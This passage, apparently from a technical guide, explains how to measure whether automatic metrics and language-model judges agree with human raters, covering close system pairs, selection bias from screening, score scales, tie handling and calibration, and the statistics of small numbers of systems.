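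COMET and BLEU also differ most in the middle band, by 16 points. The difference is only 5 points on the clearest pairs, because both metrics are nearly always right, and about 10 on the non-significant pairs, probably because noise in the human verdicts reduces it. The most useful pairs for telling metrics apart seem to be those that are hard for a metric but that raters have scored often enough to show which system they prefer.

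Another reason to favour clear gaps is that picking the wrong system does more harm when the gap is large. Suppose a developer always adopts the system that the metric scores higher. In the example, the original metric scores the worse system higher in two pairs, and the developer loses 0.1 points each time, or 0.02 per pair over all ten. The rival metric does so in only one pair, but the developer loses 0.5 points, or 0.05 per pair, so the original metric does less harm despite its lower match rate.

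Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, make a similar argument about language-model judges. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength $\theta$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = \theta_i - \theta_j$$

The odds of $i$ winning are then $e^{\Delta}$. With a gap of 0.1, the stronger competitor wins 52.5% of the time, so it is unsurprising when a judge picks the weaker one. The stronger competitor wins 95% of the time when the gap is 3, so picking the weaker one is strong evidence of a mistake. A plain agreement rate weights both verdicts equally.

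Brocai and Becker tested this with simulated judges that all agreed with simulated human verdicts on exactly 60% of comparisons. The judges differed only in whether their disagreements fell on close or distant pairs. Judges with more disagreements on distant pairs produced rankings that matched the true ranking less closely. Raising the overall agreement rate reduced the differences between judges.

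They also had six small language models compare 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality, judging every pair in both orders. Judges that more often gave the same verdict in both orders on distant pairs tended to produce better rankings, with a correlation of 0.90 across the twelve combinations of judge and dataset. For close pairs the correlation was 0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with only twelve points. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of the readability pairs, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, but the two models' rankings were almost equally accurate.

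These results are about ranking individual texts, where a judge's random mistakes on one close pair can cancel out over many other comparisons. In a verdict on whole systems, that cancelling has already happened, so any mistake that remains is likely to stay. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and for tasks such as ranking the best current models. They recommend reporting results by the size of the gap rather than discarding pairs with small gaps.

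### The gaps that developers face

Developers seldom need a metric to tell a good system from a terrible one. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) examined the improvements reported in 23 papers from 2020 and 2021 that tested summarizers on the same collection of news articles. The best system beat the runner-up by an average of 0.49 points on ROUGE-1. The largest lead was 1.28 points, while the systems that testers use to validate ROUGE can be 5 or 10 points apart.

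They then recalculated ROUGE's agreement with human raters, using only pairs of systems whose ROUGE-1 scores were within 0.5 points of each other. The human ratings came from two datasets: SummEval, which covers 16 systems, and REALSumm, which covers 25.

| Dataset | Kendall's τ, all pairs | Kendall's τ, pairs within 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| REALSumm | 0.73 | 0.0 |

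Expressed as match rates, ROUGE's agreement with the raters fell from roughly 73% to 54% on SummEval and from 87% to 50% on REALSumm. BERTScore's τ on SummEval also fell, from 0.77 on all pairs to 0.42 on the 20% of pairs with the closest BERTScores. When systems were far apart, every metric tested agreed with the raters almost perfectly.

The evidence that ROUGE is useless for systems that score this close together is thin, though. Sixteen systems make 120 pairs, and about a fifth of them were within 0.5 points, so the 0.08 correlation means ROUGE agreed with the human raters on about 13 pairs out of 24. Even if those pairs were independent, a metric with a true agreement rate of 70% could do that badly by chance. Each system also had only 100 human-rated summaries, too few to settle many of the close pairs. Deutsch and colleagues also say that the small number of pairs and the noisy ratings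 make it hard to reach a definite conclusion. The study does establish that most of ROUGE's respectable correlation came from pairs that researchers wouldn't have needed ROUGE to compare.

If systems get closer in quality over time, the same metric will seem to get worse. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024), Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues enlarged the Microsoft dataset to 6,530 pairs and split it by year. BLEU picked the same winner as the raters in 73.9% of pairs from 2019–2021 and 61.3% from 2022–2023. CometKiwi, a neural metric that needs no reference translation, fell from 84.3% to 74.5%. All ten metrics fell, by between 8 and 15 points. The metrics themselves had not changed, so the pairs or the ratings must have. One explanation in the paper is that newer systems are closer in quality, but the later test sets also covered more subjects and Microsoft had changed its rating procedure.

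The effect appears to be at least as large for a language-model judge, based on the item-level results in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026). Five experts compared six research assistants' long answers to computer science questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the same answers. Both the experts and the model could declare ties, so guessing would be right less than half the time.

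| Systems compared | Judge agrees with expert | Experts agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| The two best | 43.4% | 55.3% |
| All six | 51.6% | 55.0% |
| One of the best and the worst | 83.7% | 73.1% |

If the study spread its comparisons evenly, each result for two systems rests on only about 40 pairs of answers, but a 40-point difference is far too large to be explained by the small sample. Disagreement among the experts doesn't fully explain it either, because they agreed with each other as often on the two best systems as on all six, while the judge's agreement with them was 8 points lower on the two best. Hwang and colleagues conclude that an agreement figure means little unless readers know which systems were compared, and they give this as one reason their figure is lower than those of several similar benchmarks.

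### Three ways to define a close pair

The studies above define a close pair differently. Kocmi and colleagues used the statistical significance of the difference in human scores, whereas Deutsch and colleagues used the size of the difference in metric scores. A tester can also use the size of the difference in human scores, as when the five-system example was split at 0.5 points.

| Rule for including a pair | Question that the match rate answers |
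|---|---|
| Size of the human gap | If people see a difference this large, how often does the metric find it? |
| Significance of the human gap | When this human study could name a winner, how often did the metric name the same one? |
| Size of the metric's gap | If the metric shows a lead this large, how often do people agree? |

Choosing pairs by the size of the difference in their human ratings is the easiest rule to apply in another study, provided that the rating scale is the same. It shows how sensitive the metric is to differences that people care about.

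Whether a difference is significant depends on the number of ratings as well as on the systems. In the example, suppose individual ratings are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. With 100 ratings per system, two averages must differ by about 0.28 to be significant at the 5% level, so both close pairs are excluded and the metric scores 100%. With 1,000 ratings per system and the same averages, a difference of 0.09 is enough, so the close pairs are included and the metric's score falls to 80%. Match rates on "significant pairs" from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies had similar numbers of ratings.

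Both of these rules leave out pairs of systems that people find equally good, so they cannot reveal when a metric scores one system in such a pair clearly higher than the other.

A developer who has metric scores but no human ratings can use only a rule based on the metric's gap. In the example, the metric picks the same winner as the human raters on all seven pairs where its scores differ by more than 4 points, but on only one of the three pairs where they differ by 4 or less. That pair, A and D, counts as easy by the human gap of 0.7 but close by the metric's gap of 4.

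*Navigating the Metrics Maze* provides a table for converting the metric gap between two systems into a match rate, which is how often the metric and human raters pick the same winner. For each gap size, the paper takes the 300 system pairs with the nearest gaps, computes their match rate, and then fits a smooth curve through the results.

| Match rate with the raters | Lead needed in BLEU | Lead needed in CometKiwi |
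|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 1.39 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 0.53 |
| 90% | never reached | 0.85 |

The figures come from one company's systems, and they held only roughly on WMT data, where some metrics did better than in the table and others much worse. They are still more informative than a single match rate, because someone with a BLEU lead of half a point can see that it predicts the human raters' choice little better than a coin toss.

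Pairs can also be filtered by whether the metric's own difference is significant. When Kocmi and colleagues ignored pairs in which it was not, COMET's match rate rose from 83.4% to 95.1% and BLEU's from 74.6% to 83.4%. But some of the ignored pairs had a real winner, as the raters had found a significant difference in 17% of the pairs that COMET's test excluded and 27% of those that BLEU's did.

Choosing pairs by the gap between their metric scores is less suitable for comparing metrics with one another. Two systems with nearly equal ROUGE scores may have very different BERTScores, so the rule selects a different set of pairs for each metric. Any metric, however good, can also be expected to agree with human raters somewhat less often on the selected pairs, because those are the pairs its scores separate least.

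### Pairs that the metric helped to choose

Pairs can also be selected before anyone sets out to test a metric. At Microsoft, human raters normally evaluated a new model only if its BLEU score had gone up. Among pairs that the raters scored significantly differently, BLEU agreed with them on 99.4% of 161 in-house comparisons, but on 90.7% of 246 comparisons between a Microsoft model and another company's system. COMET agreed with them on about 98% of both groups.

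If developers applied the screen strictly, BLEU favoured the newer model in every in-house pair. BLEU's match rate of 99.4% would then be the proportion of screened models that people preferred to the older model. Always picking the newer model, without looking at any translations, would have given the same rate.

A screen inflates the match rate more when more of the candidates are real improvements. Suppose developers build 100 new models, 80 of them better than their predecessors, and the metric identifies the better model 75% of the time. It gives a higher score to 60 of the 80 better models and to 5 of the 20 worse ones. The raters see only these 65 and prefer the new model in 60 cases, so the metric appears to be 92% accurate, even though the screen rejected 20 better models. If only half of the candidates had been improvements, the same screen would have left the match rate at 75%.

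By the same arithmetic, screening alone could raise BLEU's agreement with human raters from 90.7% to 99.4% only if about 94% of Microsoft's candidates were real improvements. But the 99.4% figure is based on a single mismatch, and allowing for chance lowers the required share to about three quarters. That share is quite plausible for pairs that compare a team's latest model with its best one from the year before.

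Kocmi and colleagues' other explanation was that the in-house pairs were easy, and eleven of the twelve metrics did score above 95% on them. Other metrics that compare a translation with a reference also did much better on these pairs. ChrF, which counts shared character sequences, rose from 91.5% to 98.1%. The pairs may have been easy, or screening with BLEU may also have helped metrics that resemble it.

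The larger dataset from 2024 shows the same split. A lead of 2 BLEU points matched the raters about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, and about 55% of the time when the systems were unrelated. The rate for all pairs together is about 77%, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second. CometKiwi did about equally well on both. Kocmi and colleagues attribute BLEU's weakness on unrelated systems to the difficulty of weighing different styles and kinds of error, and advise against using it on such systems at all. Screening may again explain some of the 90%, since this dataset extends the earlier one.

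A metric can have the opposite problem when developers use it to build a system. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) trained the same small language model to translate from English into Chinese, each time on 80,000 examples chosen with a different metric. Each of the three metrics then gave its highest score to the model trained on the examples it had selected. Without human ratings of these models, we can't tell which was best, but at most one of the three metrics can have been right.

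At WMT 2024, one system used COMET to choose among its own candidate translations. Automatic metrics ranked it first for all eleven language pairs, but human raters did not. Pombal and colleagues measured soft pairwise accuracy on pairs of systems that included this one. COMET and three other neural metrics scored 0.82 to 0.83 on all of these pairs, but only 0.65 to 0.68 when the other system was a strong model such as GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The systems in those pairs were also closer in quality, so the use of COMET may not explain the whole drop. Switching to another neural metric did not help, presumably because these metrics are trained on similar data and share the same weaknesses.

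### Fixing the rule and reporting by gap

A tester who has already seen the metric's scores can usually find a defensible rule for choosing pairs that gives the result they want. In the example, using all the pairs gives 80%, dropping the outlier E gives 67%, and keeping only the pairs with wide gaps gives 100%. The tester should therefore write down the rule, including any cut-offs, before looking at any metric scores.

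In their study of language-model judges, Han and Kim used only the human votes to choose which pairs to compare. Among nine chatbots, 33 pairs had enough votes, and they selected the 23 with a significant winner. They froze that list, along with the prompt and the analysis code, before requesting the verdicts on which they based their results. They also repeated one of their main comparisons on all 33 pairs to show whether the restriction had mattered.

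Sometimes a good reason to exclude a system emerges only after the results are in. In Hwang and colleagues' study, the judge ranked a research assistant called Elicit second of six, and the experts ranked it fifth. Leaving it out raised the system-level τ from 0.40 to 0.70. Hwang and colleagues suspect that they put Elicit at a disadvantage with the experts by converting its reports to a standard format, which would be a fair reason to exclude it. But the disagreement drew their attention to Elicit, and researchers are unlikely to check the formatting of a system on which the judge and the experts agree. They published both figures, which is the right way to handle such a case.

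Removing each system in turn and recalculating also helps. Shayegh and Kazemi did this with WMT data and found that the ranking of the metrics depended on which translation systems were in the pool. They suspected that removing a system changed the test's balance between accuracy and fluency, but holding that balance fixed did not make the rankings stable, and the cause is still unknown.

Reports should then group the results by size of gap and give the number of pairs in each band. In the example, the metric picks the same winner as the human raters in 0 of 2 pairs at a gap of 0.1, 4 of 4 at gaps of 0.5 to 0.7, and 4 of 4 at gaps of 1.1 to 1.8. Readers can use the formula at the start of this section to weight each band by how often they expect gaps of that size. For example, a developer who expects human raters to find no significant difference in 70% of future comparisons could use the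 Microsoft figures to estimate a match rate of 0.3 × 96.5% + 0.7 × 70%, or about 78%, for COMET and about 68% for BLEU.

Such an estimate assumes that the developer's pairs resemble the tester's in everything except the gap. The difference between related and unrelated systems shows that this assumption can be badly wrong, so the test needs the kind of pairs that the metric will be used to compare. If the metric will be used to choose among the best current chatbots, the test needs several strong chatbots and enough human ratings to separate them. A metric for screening new versions of a single model should be tested on pairs of successive versions. These should include a random sample of the versions that the metric scored lower than their predecessors, because human raters would otherwise never see them.

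## How score scales and ties change the winner

The match rate requires a human winner and a metric winner for every pair of systems. The human winner can depend on how the tester combines the ratings. Suppose raters use a 1-to-5 scale to score two systems' answers to the same four questions.

| System | Ratings | Mean | Questions won | Share rated 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4, 4, 4, 1 | 3.25 | 3 | 75% |
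| Y | 3, 3, 3, 5 | 3.5 | 1 | 25% |

Y has the higher mean rating, but X is rated higher on three of the four questions. X also has the higher pass rate, 75% to 25%, when the pass mark is 4. Lowering the pass mark to 3 puts Y ahead, 100% to 75%.

### Averages and wins

The mean counts the size of each difference, so Y's four-point lead on the last question outweighs X's three one-point leads. The mean therefore depends on how many points each rating is worth. If ratings of 1, 3, 4 and 5 were worth 0, 50, 90 and 100 points, X would have the higher mean, 67.5 against 62.5, even though no rater changed their mind about which answer was better. X would still win 75% of the questions, because the win rate uses only the order of the two ratings.

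Suppose a metric gives all eight answers the same ratings that the raters gave. A tester who picks the human winner by mean rating and the metric's winner by win rate will still record a mismatch. This is an easy mistake when people score answers one at a time and a language-model judge picks the better of two. The tester can avoid it by turning the human scores into a win, loss or tie on each question before counting. The judge's choices can't be turned into scores, because a choice between two answers doesn't record how much better one of them was.

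*Better than Average* (Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compared ranking systems by mean score with ranking them by a Bradley–Terry model of item-by-item wins. (With only two systems, the Bradley–Terry winner is the one that wins more items.) The comparison covered 296 combinations of a dataset and a metric, from translation, summarization, image captioning and dialogue. The two methods ordered 9% of the 73,471 system pairs differently and put a different system first in 40% of the combinations. Larger test sets reduced the disagreement only up to a point. On data like these, a metric that copied every human score would match the raters on only about 91% of pairs if the tester used means for the metric and wins for the raters, or the reverse.

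Peyrard and colleagues recommend counting wins, mainly because averaging each system's scores separately ignores how the systems compare on each item, but also because a few extreme scores can decide a mean. They consider a system that is slightly worse on many easy items and much better on a few hard ones, and argue that a test set should contain more hard items if those matter more. That works when the tester has picked too few hard items, but not when serious mistakes are rare in normal use, since a representative test set will also contain few of them. If X got its rating of 1 for dangerous medical advice, most developers would want the result to reflect that, but a win rate treats it like any other lost question.

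Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, show that global and pairwise scores can each go wrong. In one experiment, nine models estimated the probability that a comment was toxic. In each pairwise comparison, the model whose estimate was closer to the right answer won, and a tie counted as half a win. XGBoost, the least accurate of the nine, came first in the Bradley–Terry ranking. Its estimates were always 0 or 1, so whenever it was right, it beat every model with a less extreme estimate. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between accuracy and Bradley–Terry strength was −0.23. Rounding every estimate to 0 or 1 turned 88% of the comparisons into ties and raised the correlation to 0.93.

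Levtsov and Ustalov also added long random strings to 5% of the outputs of six text generators, then ranked the damaged and undamaged versions together. The damaged version of Llama 2 ranked ninth of twelve by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn an output into the reference text. It ranked fifth by Bradley–Terry, because the damage affected only one comparison in twenty. They conclude that global scores such as accuracy give more reliable rankings overall but can underestimate strong models that make rare, large errors. The lower rank is an underestimate only if users would tolerate one garbled answer in twenty.

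Win rates can also form a cycle. Suppose three systems are rated on the same three questions. P gets 3, 2 and 1, Q gets 2, 1 and 3, and R gets 1, 3 and 2. P beats Q on two of the three questions, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two, yet all three have a mean of 2. A metric that ranks systems by their average scores cannot match all three winners, because average scores cannot form a cycle.

### Coarse and fine scales

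A scale with few levels can hide a consistent difference. Suppose one system's answers to ten questions all deserve 3.4, while another's deserve 2.6 on the first nine and 3.6 on the tenth. If raters must round to whole numbers, the systems tie at 3 on the first nine questions, and the second system wins the tenth by 4 to 3. The second system then has more wins and a higher mean score, although the first is clearly better on nine of the ten questions.

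A scale with many possible values can still produce many ties if the judge uses only a few of them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored answers to Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values, and 66.5% of the comparisons between two answers to the same prompt were ties. With the reference scores released with the data, only 16.1% were ties.

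Landesberg then showed the same judge, GPT-5, both answers at once. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. For pairs that had tied when scored separately but not in the reference scores, the judge now nearly always named a winner, and its accuracy was 78.5%. So GPT-5 could often tell apart answers to which it had given equal scores separately.

Bunching near the top of the scale also causes ties. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), several judges rated the answers in each pair separately, on a scale of 1 to 5. Llama 70B gave the preferred answer a higher rating in 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in only 16.9%. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports that a judge comparing two answers side by side sometimes prefers the one it scored lower when rating them separately, so testers have to validate a judge in the format that developers will use.

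Scales with many decimal places have the opposite problem. Suppose two systems' translations are equally good on 60 of 100 sentences, but a metric gives the first system 0.001 more on each, perhaps because of its punctuation. On the other 40 sentences, the second system is better, and the metric gives it 0.2 more. The first system wins 60% of the comparisons, although the second system's mean score is about 0.08 higher. If the tester treats any difference below 0.01 as a tie, the second system wins 40 to 0.

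### What to do with a tie

Testers can drop ties, count each one as half a win, or treat a tie as a third possible verdict. With two systems, choosing between the first two methods can change the margin but not the winner, because both win rates are above 50% whenever wins outnumber losses. If a system wins 40 comparisons, ties 35 and loses 25, its win rate is 62% without the ties and 57.5% with each tie counted as half a win. A tester who required a majority of all 100 comparisons would find no winner.

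The choice matters far more for item-level agreement. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), language models compared pairs of passages for relevance to a search query, and one passage in each pair had a higher relevance grade. A Gemma model chose the better passage in 50.4% of comparisons and the worse one in 5.9%, and labeled the other 43.7% ties. The table shows three ways to report those verdicts, each with the score a judge would get by picking at random among the allowed verdicts.

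| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Agreement | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 50.4 / (50.4 + 5.9) | 89% | 50% |
| Half credit | 50.4 + 43.7 / 2 | 72% | 50% |
| Third verdict | 50.4 | 50% | 33% |

The 89% helps in deciding how far to trust the model when it names a winner. But it doesn't show that the model named one in only 56% of comparisons, and a judge could score higher by calling a tie whenever it was unsure. In *WebDevJudge* (2025), which tests models as judges of web development, excluding ties substantially raised agreement for every evaluator.

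Human raters also agree less often when ties are counted. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare chatbots' answers to a set of questions called MT-Bench. On the first question in each conversation, two people agreed 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without them. On follow-up questions, the figures were 67% and 82%. Part of the increase comes from chance, because leaving out ties raises the agreement expected from random guessing from 33% to 50%.

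The rest comes from disagreement about what counts as a tie. With ties included, people agreed on about 454 of 721 votes (63%). Without ties, they agreed on about 388 of 479 (81%). The other 242 votes involved at least one tie, and people agreed on only about 66 of them (27%). Giving half credit when one person called a tie and the other named a winner would put overall agreement at about 75%. A paper that compares a judge's agreement without ties to a human figure with ties could therefore make the judge look 18 points better than people when it is only equal to them.

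Dropping ties can also make judges look more alike. On Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4 agreed with users 64% of the time and an early version of Claude 53%. Without ties, the rates were 87% and 84%. But GPT-4's rate was based on 1,944 votes and Claude's on only 1,475, because more of Claude's verdicts were ties or changed when the two answers swapped places.

The 33% chance level applies to a judge that picks each of the three verdicts equally often at random. A judge that always answers "tie" scores the percentage of human verdicts that are ties, which can be much higher.

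### Ties in Kendall's τ and how to calibrate them

Averages over many items rarely tie, so the way ties are handled hardly affects a match rate based on means. Ties are a serious problem, though, when researchers check how well metrics order individual translations. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) counted ties in WMT's 2022 English–German data, where professional translators had marked errors. The translators' scores tied in 53% of the pairs of translations of the same sentence, usually because neither translation had any errors. Scores from Metric-X, a trained metric that gives many decimal places, tied on 0.7% of pairs, while scores from a metric that uses GPT-4 as the scorer tied on 69.6%.

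Kendall's τ comes in several versions that treat ties differently, and none of those that WMT had used rewards a metric for correctly finding a tie. A small example from the paper shows what goes wrong. Six translations have these scores:

| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Human raters | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 |
| First metric | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 |
| Second metric | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

The six translations make 15 pairs. The raters' scores tie in six pairs and differ in nine. The first metric has the same six ties and orders eight of the other nine pairs correctly. The second metric orders all nine correctly but gives different scores to the translations in each of the six tied pairs. Yet τ-b, the version of τ that WMT used in 2021 and 2022, is 0.78 for the first metric and 0.77 for the second. A version that WMT used for most of the decade before is 0.78 for the first and 1 for the second. This older version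 ignores the pairs where the raters' scores tie, and in the remaining pairs it counts every tie in the metric's scores as a mistake.

Metrics can exploit these rules. τ-b is undefined when a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, and researchers left such sentences out of the average. A metric could therefore raise its average by giving all translations of its hardest sentences the same score. In the 2022 data, the metric MaTESe beat Metric-X by 0.281 to 0.270, but its average covered 773 sentences and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On those 773 sentences alone, Metric-X scored 0.296. Under the older version of τ, MaTESe could have gone from −0.46 to about 0.15 just by breaking its ties at random.

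Deutsch and colleagues propose replacing τ with an accuracy that gives credit for ties:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs in the correct order} + \text{pairs where both sides tie}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

In the example, the first metric scores 14/15, or 93%, and the second 9/15, or 60%. Every pair counts, so hard sentences can no longer be left out. But this accuracy alone would be unfair to metrics like Metric-X, whose scores almost never tie exactly. The second part of the proposal, tie calibration, therefore finds a threshold for each metric and treats score differences below it as ties. It tries the differences between the metric's scores as thresholds and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy.

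The same steps work on the five systems, A to E, from the earlier example. Suppose the tester counts a difference of 0.1 between human scores as a tie. Then A ties with B, C ties with D, and the other eight pairs each have a winner.

| Metric differences treated as ties | Correct winners | Correct ties | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 80% |
| 2 or less | 8 | 1 | 90% |
| 4 or less | 7 | 2 | 90% |
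| 6 or less | 6 | 2 | 80% |
| All | 0 | 2 | 20% |

The best thresholds give 90% agreement with the raters. No threshold gives 100%, because the metric puts C and D exactly as far apart as A and D. Any threshold that ties C and D therefore also ties A and D, but the raters clearly preferred A to D.

Calibration changed the metrics' order considerably. On the English–German data, the GPT-4 metric ranked first of 18 under τ-b, fifteenth under the older version of τ and sixth under calibrated accuracy. Metric-X had the highest calibrated accuracy, 60.5%, which is only about seven points above the 53.4% scored by a dummy metric that calls every pair a tie. Readers need the dummy's score to interpret the others.

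The tester sets the threshold on the same data used to score the metric, so every metric looks a little better than it would on new data. Deutsch and colleagues tested how well thresholds carry over between WMT's 2021 and 2022 data. For BLEURT-20, another trained metric, using one year's English–German threshold on the other year's data lowered accuracy by only about 2%. The Chinese–English threshold did not carry over, probably because 23% of the human pairs were ties in 2021 and 41% in 2022. They argue that calibration is still fair for comparing metrics on one dataset, which seems right, since every metric gets the same help. Developers shouldn't treat the threshold as the smallest difference that matters, though. It can also give odd results. With a threshold just above 1, for example, a score of 2 ties with both 1 and 3, but 1 and 3 do not tie with each other.

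WMT adopted the method for individual translations, and papers on newer metrics such as *TASER* (2025) report results from it. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) proposes correlating the differences between pairs of scores instead, which gives larger differences more influence.

### What a one-point lead means

A one-point lead between two systems can be strong evidence on one metric and weak evidence on another, even when both metrics use a 100-point scale. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* by Kocmi and colleagues includes a table that converts leads in BLEU, CometKiwi and several other metrics into match rates. The one-point figures here are estimates from the nearest values in that table.

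| Metric | Match rate at a one-point lead | Lead needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | about 64% | 2.34 |
| COMET-20 | about 66% | 2.10 |
| ChrF | 70% | 1.63 |
| xCOMET-XXL | about 75% | 1.24 |
| COMET-22 | about 91% | 0.56 |

COMET-20 and COMET-22 are two versions of the same metric, but a one-point lead means much more on COMET-22. Many papers report COMET-22 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the lead needed for 80% agreement with human raters is 0.0056. A reader who saw that number alone might mistake it for rounding error.

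The conversion uses a curve with two constants, which Kocmi and colleagues fitted separately for each metric:

$$\text{match rate} = \frac{\varphi_1}{1 + e^{-\varphi_2 x}}$$

Here $x$ is the lead, $\varphi_1$ is the highest match rate the curve can reach, and $\varphi_2$ sets how quickly it rises. BLEU's published values correspond to a $\varphi_1$ of about 0.88 and a $\varphi_2$ of about 1, so no BLEU lead gives a 90% match rate. The curve also smooths over some rough data. In the groups of 300 system pairs behind it, the match rate reached 80% at a BLEU lead of about 3.5 points, well above the 2.34 in the table.

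Kocmi and colleagues claim that, on their data, a COMET-22 lead of 0.56 is as trustworthy as a BLEU lead of 2.34. They don't claim that a lead of 0.56 gives 80% agreement with human raters on every dataset, and on WMT's data, COMET-22 matched the raters more often than the table predicts. They lacked the data to check whether a rise from 20 to 21 BLEU means the same as a rise from 60 to 61.

The language also matters. Results were similar for translation into and out of English, but for systems translating to or from Chinese, Japanese or Korean, ChrF's curve was different, while CometKiwi's stayed much the same. WMT's organisers found larger differences between languages in 2024, when they estimated how big a metric's lead had to be for an 80% chance that the human scores differed significantly.

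| Languages | BLEU | COMET-22 (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| English–German | 5.4 | 0.018 |
| English–Spanish | 11 | 0.017 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 1.4 | 0.021 |

The BLEU figure for English–Spanish is very unreliable because the precision of the estimate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which system the organisers left out. Even without that figure, the BLEU thresholds vary widely, while the COMET-22 thresholds are close together. A two-point BLEU lead would pass the threshold for Japanese–Chinese but fall far short of the one for English–German.

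These COMET-22 leads are about three times the 0.0056 in the Microsoft data, largely because a significant difference in human ratings is harder to obtain than a human preference in the same direction. The organisers also calculated the lead needed for an 80% chance that the metric's own difference was significant. For COMET-22 this was 0.0043 to 0.0055, almost the same as Kocmi and colleagues' figure for 80% agreement with raters. The match is a coincidence and does not hold for BLEU. A BLEU lead of 0.89 to 0.97 gave the same chance of significance, but by the Microsoft curve a lead of that size predicts the raters' choice only about 63% of the time.

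## How many systems and items a match rate needs

A match rate depends on how many items people rated, how many items the metric scored, and how many systems the tester compared. SummEval, one of the summarization datasets in the 2022 study of close pairs, has human ratings for 100 summaries from each of 16 systems, but a metric can score the systems' summaries of all 11,490 articles in the test set. Papers tend to report the number of system pairs instead, which is 120 for SummEval. Those pairs are not a large sample, because they all come from the same 16 systems.

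### Why ten pairs are not ten observations

N systems make N(N−1)/2 pairs, so the five systems in the example make 10. The metric picked the raters' winner in 8 of them. If the ten results were independent, the 95% Wilson interval for the match rate, a standard range for a proportion from a small sample, would run from about 49% to 94%. Under the same assumption, a metric that picked winners at random would get at least 8 right 5.5% of the time (56 of 1,024 possible outcomes).

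The results are not independent. If the metric scores A above C and C above E, it must also score A above E. Because average scores cannot form a cycle, only 120 of the 1,024 sequences are possible, one for each order of the five systems. A metric unrelated to quality is equally likely to produce any of the 120.

OEIS's *Triangle of Mahonian numbers T(n,k)*, in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, counts the possible orders of a set of items by how many pairs each order reverses. For five systems, one order reverses no pairs, 4 reverse one pair and 9 reverse two. A metric that ranks the systems at random therefore matches the raters on at least 8 of the 10 pairs in 14 of 120 orders, or 11.7% of the time. This is about twice the chance of getting at least 8 heads in 10 coin flips. A metric needs to match 9 of the 10 pairs to beat chance at the 5% level. With three systems, a random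 ranking matches even the raters' full order one time in six.

The spread of lucky results has a simple formula. For two unrelated rankings of N systems without ties, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation* gives the variance of τ as

$$\operatorname{Var}(\tau) = \frac{2(2N+5)}{9N(N-1)}$$

For N = 5 systems, the variance of τ is 1/6 and its standard deviation is 0.41. The match rate is (1 + τ)/2, so its standard deviation is half that, about 20 percentage points. For N = 10, the variance of τ is 0.062 and the standard deviation of the match rate is about 12 points. Going from 5 to 10 systems multiplies the number of pairs by 4.5 but reduces the spread by only about 40%.

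Dividing the number of pairs by (2N + 5)/9 gives the number of independent coin flips that would have the same spread.

| Systems | Pairs | Coin flips with the same spread | Chance of 80% or more by luck | Match rate needed to beat chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 11.7% | 90% |
| 10 | 45 | 16 | 0.8% | 73% |
| 20 | 190 | 38 | about 0.01% | about 64% |

The equivalent number of coin flips grows roughly in proportion to the number of systems (a little over two per system), while the number of pairs grows with its square. If the 45 pairs from ten systems were independent, the chance of matching at least 80% of them by luck would be about 1 in 30,000. The real chance is 1 in 120, the same as the chance of putting five systems in perfect order by luck.

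The Encyclopedia of Mathematics recommends exact tables for 4 to 10 systems and a normal approximation above that. The approximation gives 7% for the five-system example, well below the exact 11.7%, but for ten systems it is very close to the exact value.

These counts help with published results too. In Han and Kim's study, with nine chatbots, the worst judge ordered 21 of 36 pairs as the voters did. A random order does at least that well 31% of the time. The two best judges got 34 pairs right, which a random order would manage about once in 8,000 tries. (A judge that compares answers side by side can produce cycles, so random orders are only an approximate baseline for it.)

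Separate sets of systems provide more independent evidence than the number of pairs suggests. Suppose a tester has a different set of five systems for each of three languages, and the metric gets 24 of the 30 pairs (80%) right. A metric that ordered each set independently at random would do this well only 0.7% of the time, slightly less often than it would reach 80% on the 45 pairs from a single set of ten systems. The advantage shrinks if the same five developers supplied the systems for every language, because a metric that favours one developer's style may do so in all three.

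### Bootstrapping items, systems or both

Ruling out a random metric is a low bar. A tester also wants to know which match rates are compatible with the data, and the usual tool is the bootstrap. To resample items:

1. Draw as many inputs as the study had, at random and with replacement, so that some inputs appear more than once and others not at all. For each input drawn, keep the human and metric scores of every system's output.
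2. Recalculate each system's human average and metric average from the inputs drawn.
3. Recalculate the match rate.
4. Repeat at least a thousand times, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

Step 1 keeps the systems' outputs for an input together because a hard input tends to lower every system's score. Drawing inputs separately for each system would add noise that the real comparison doesn't have.

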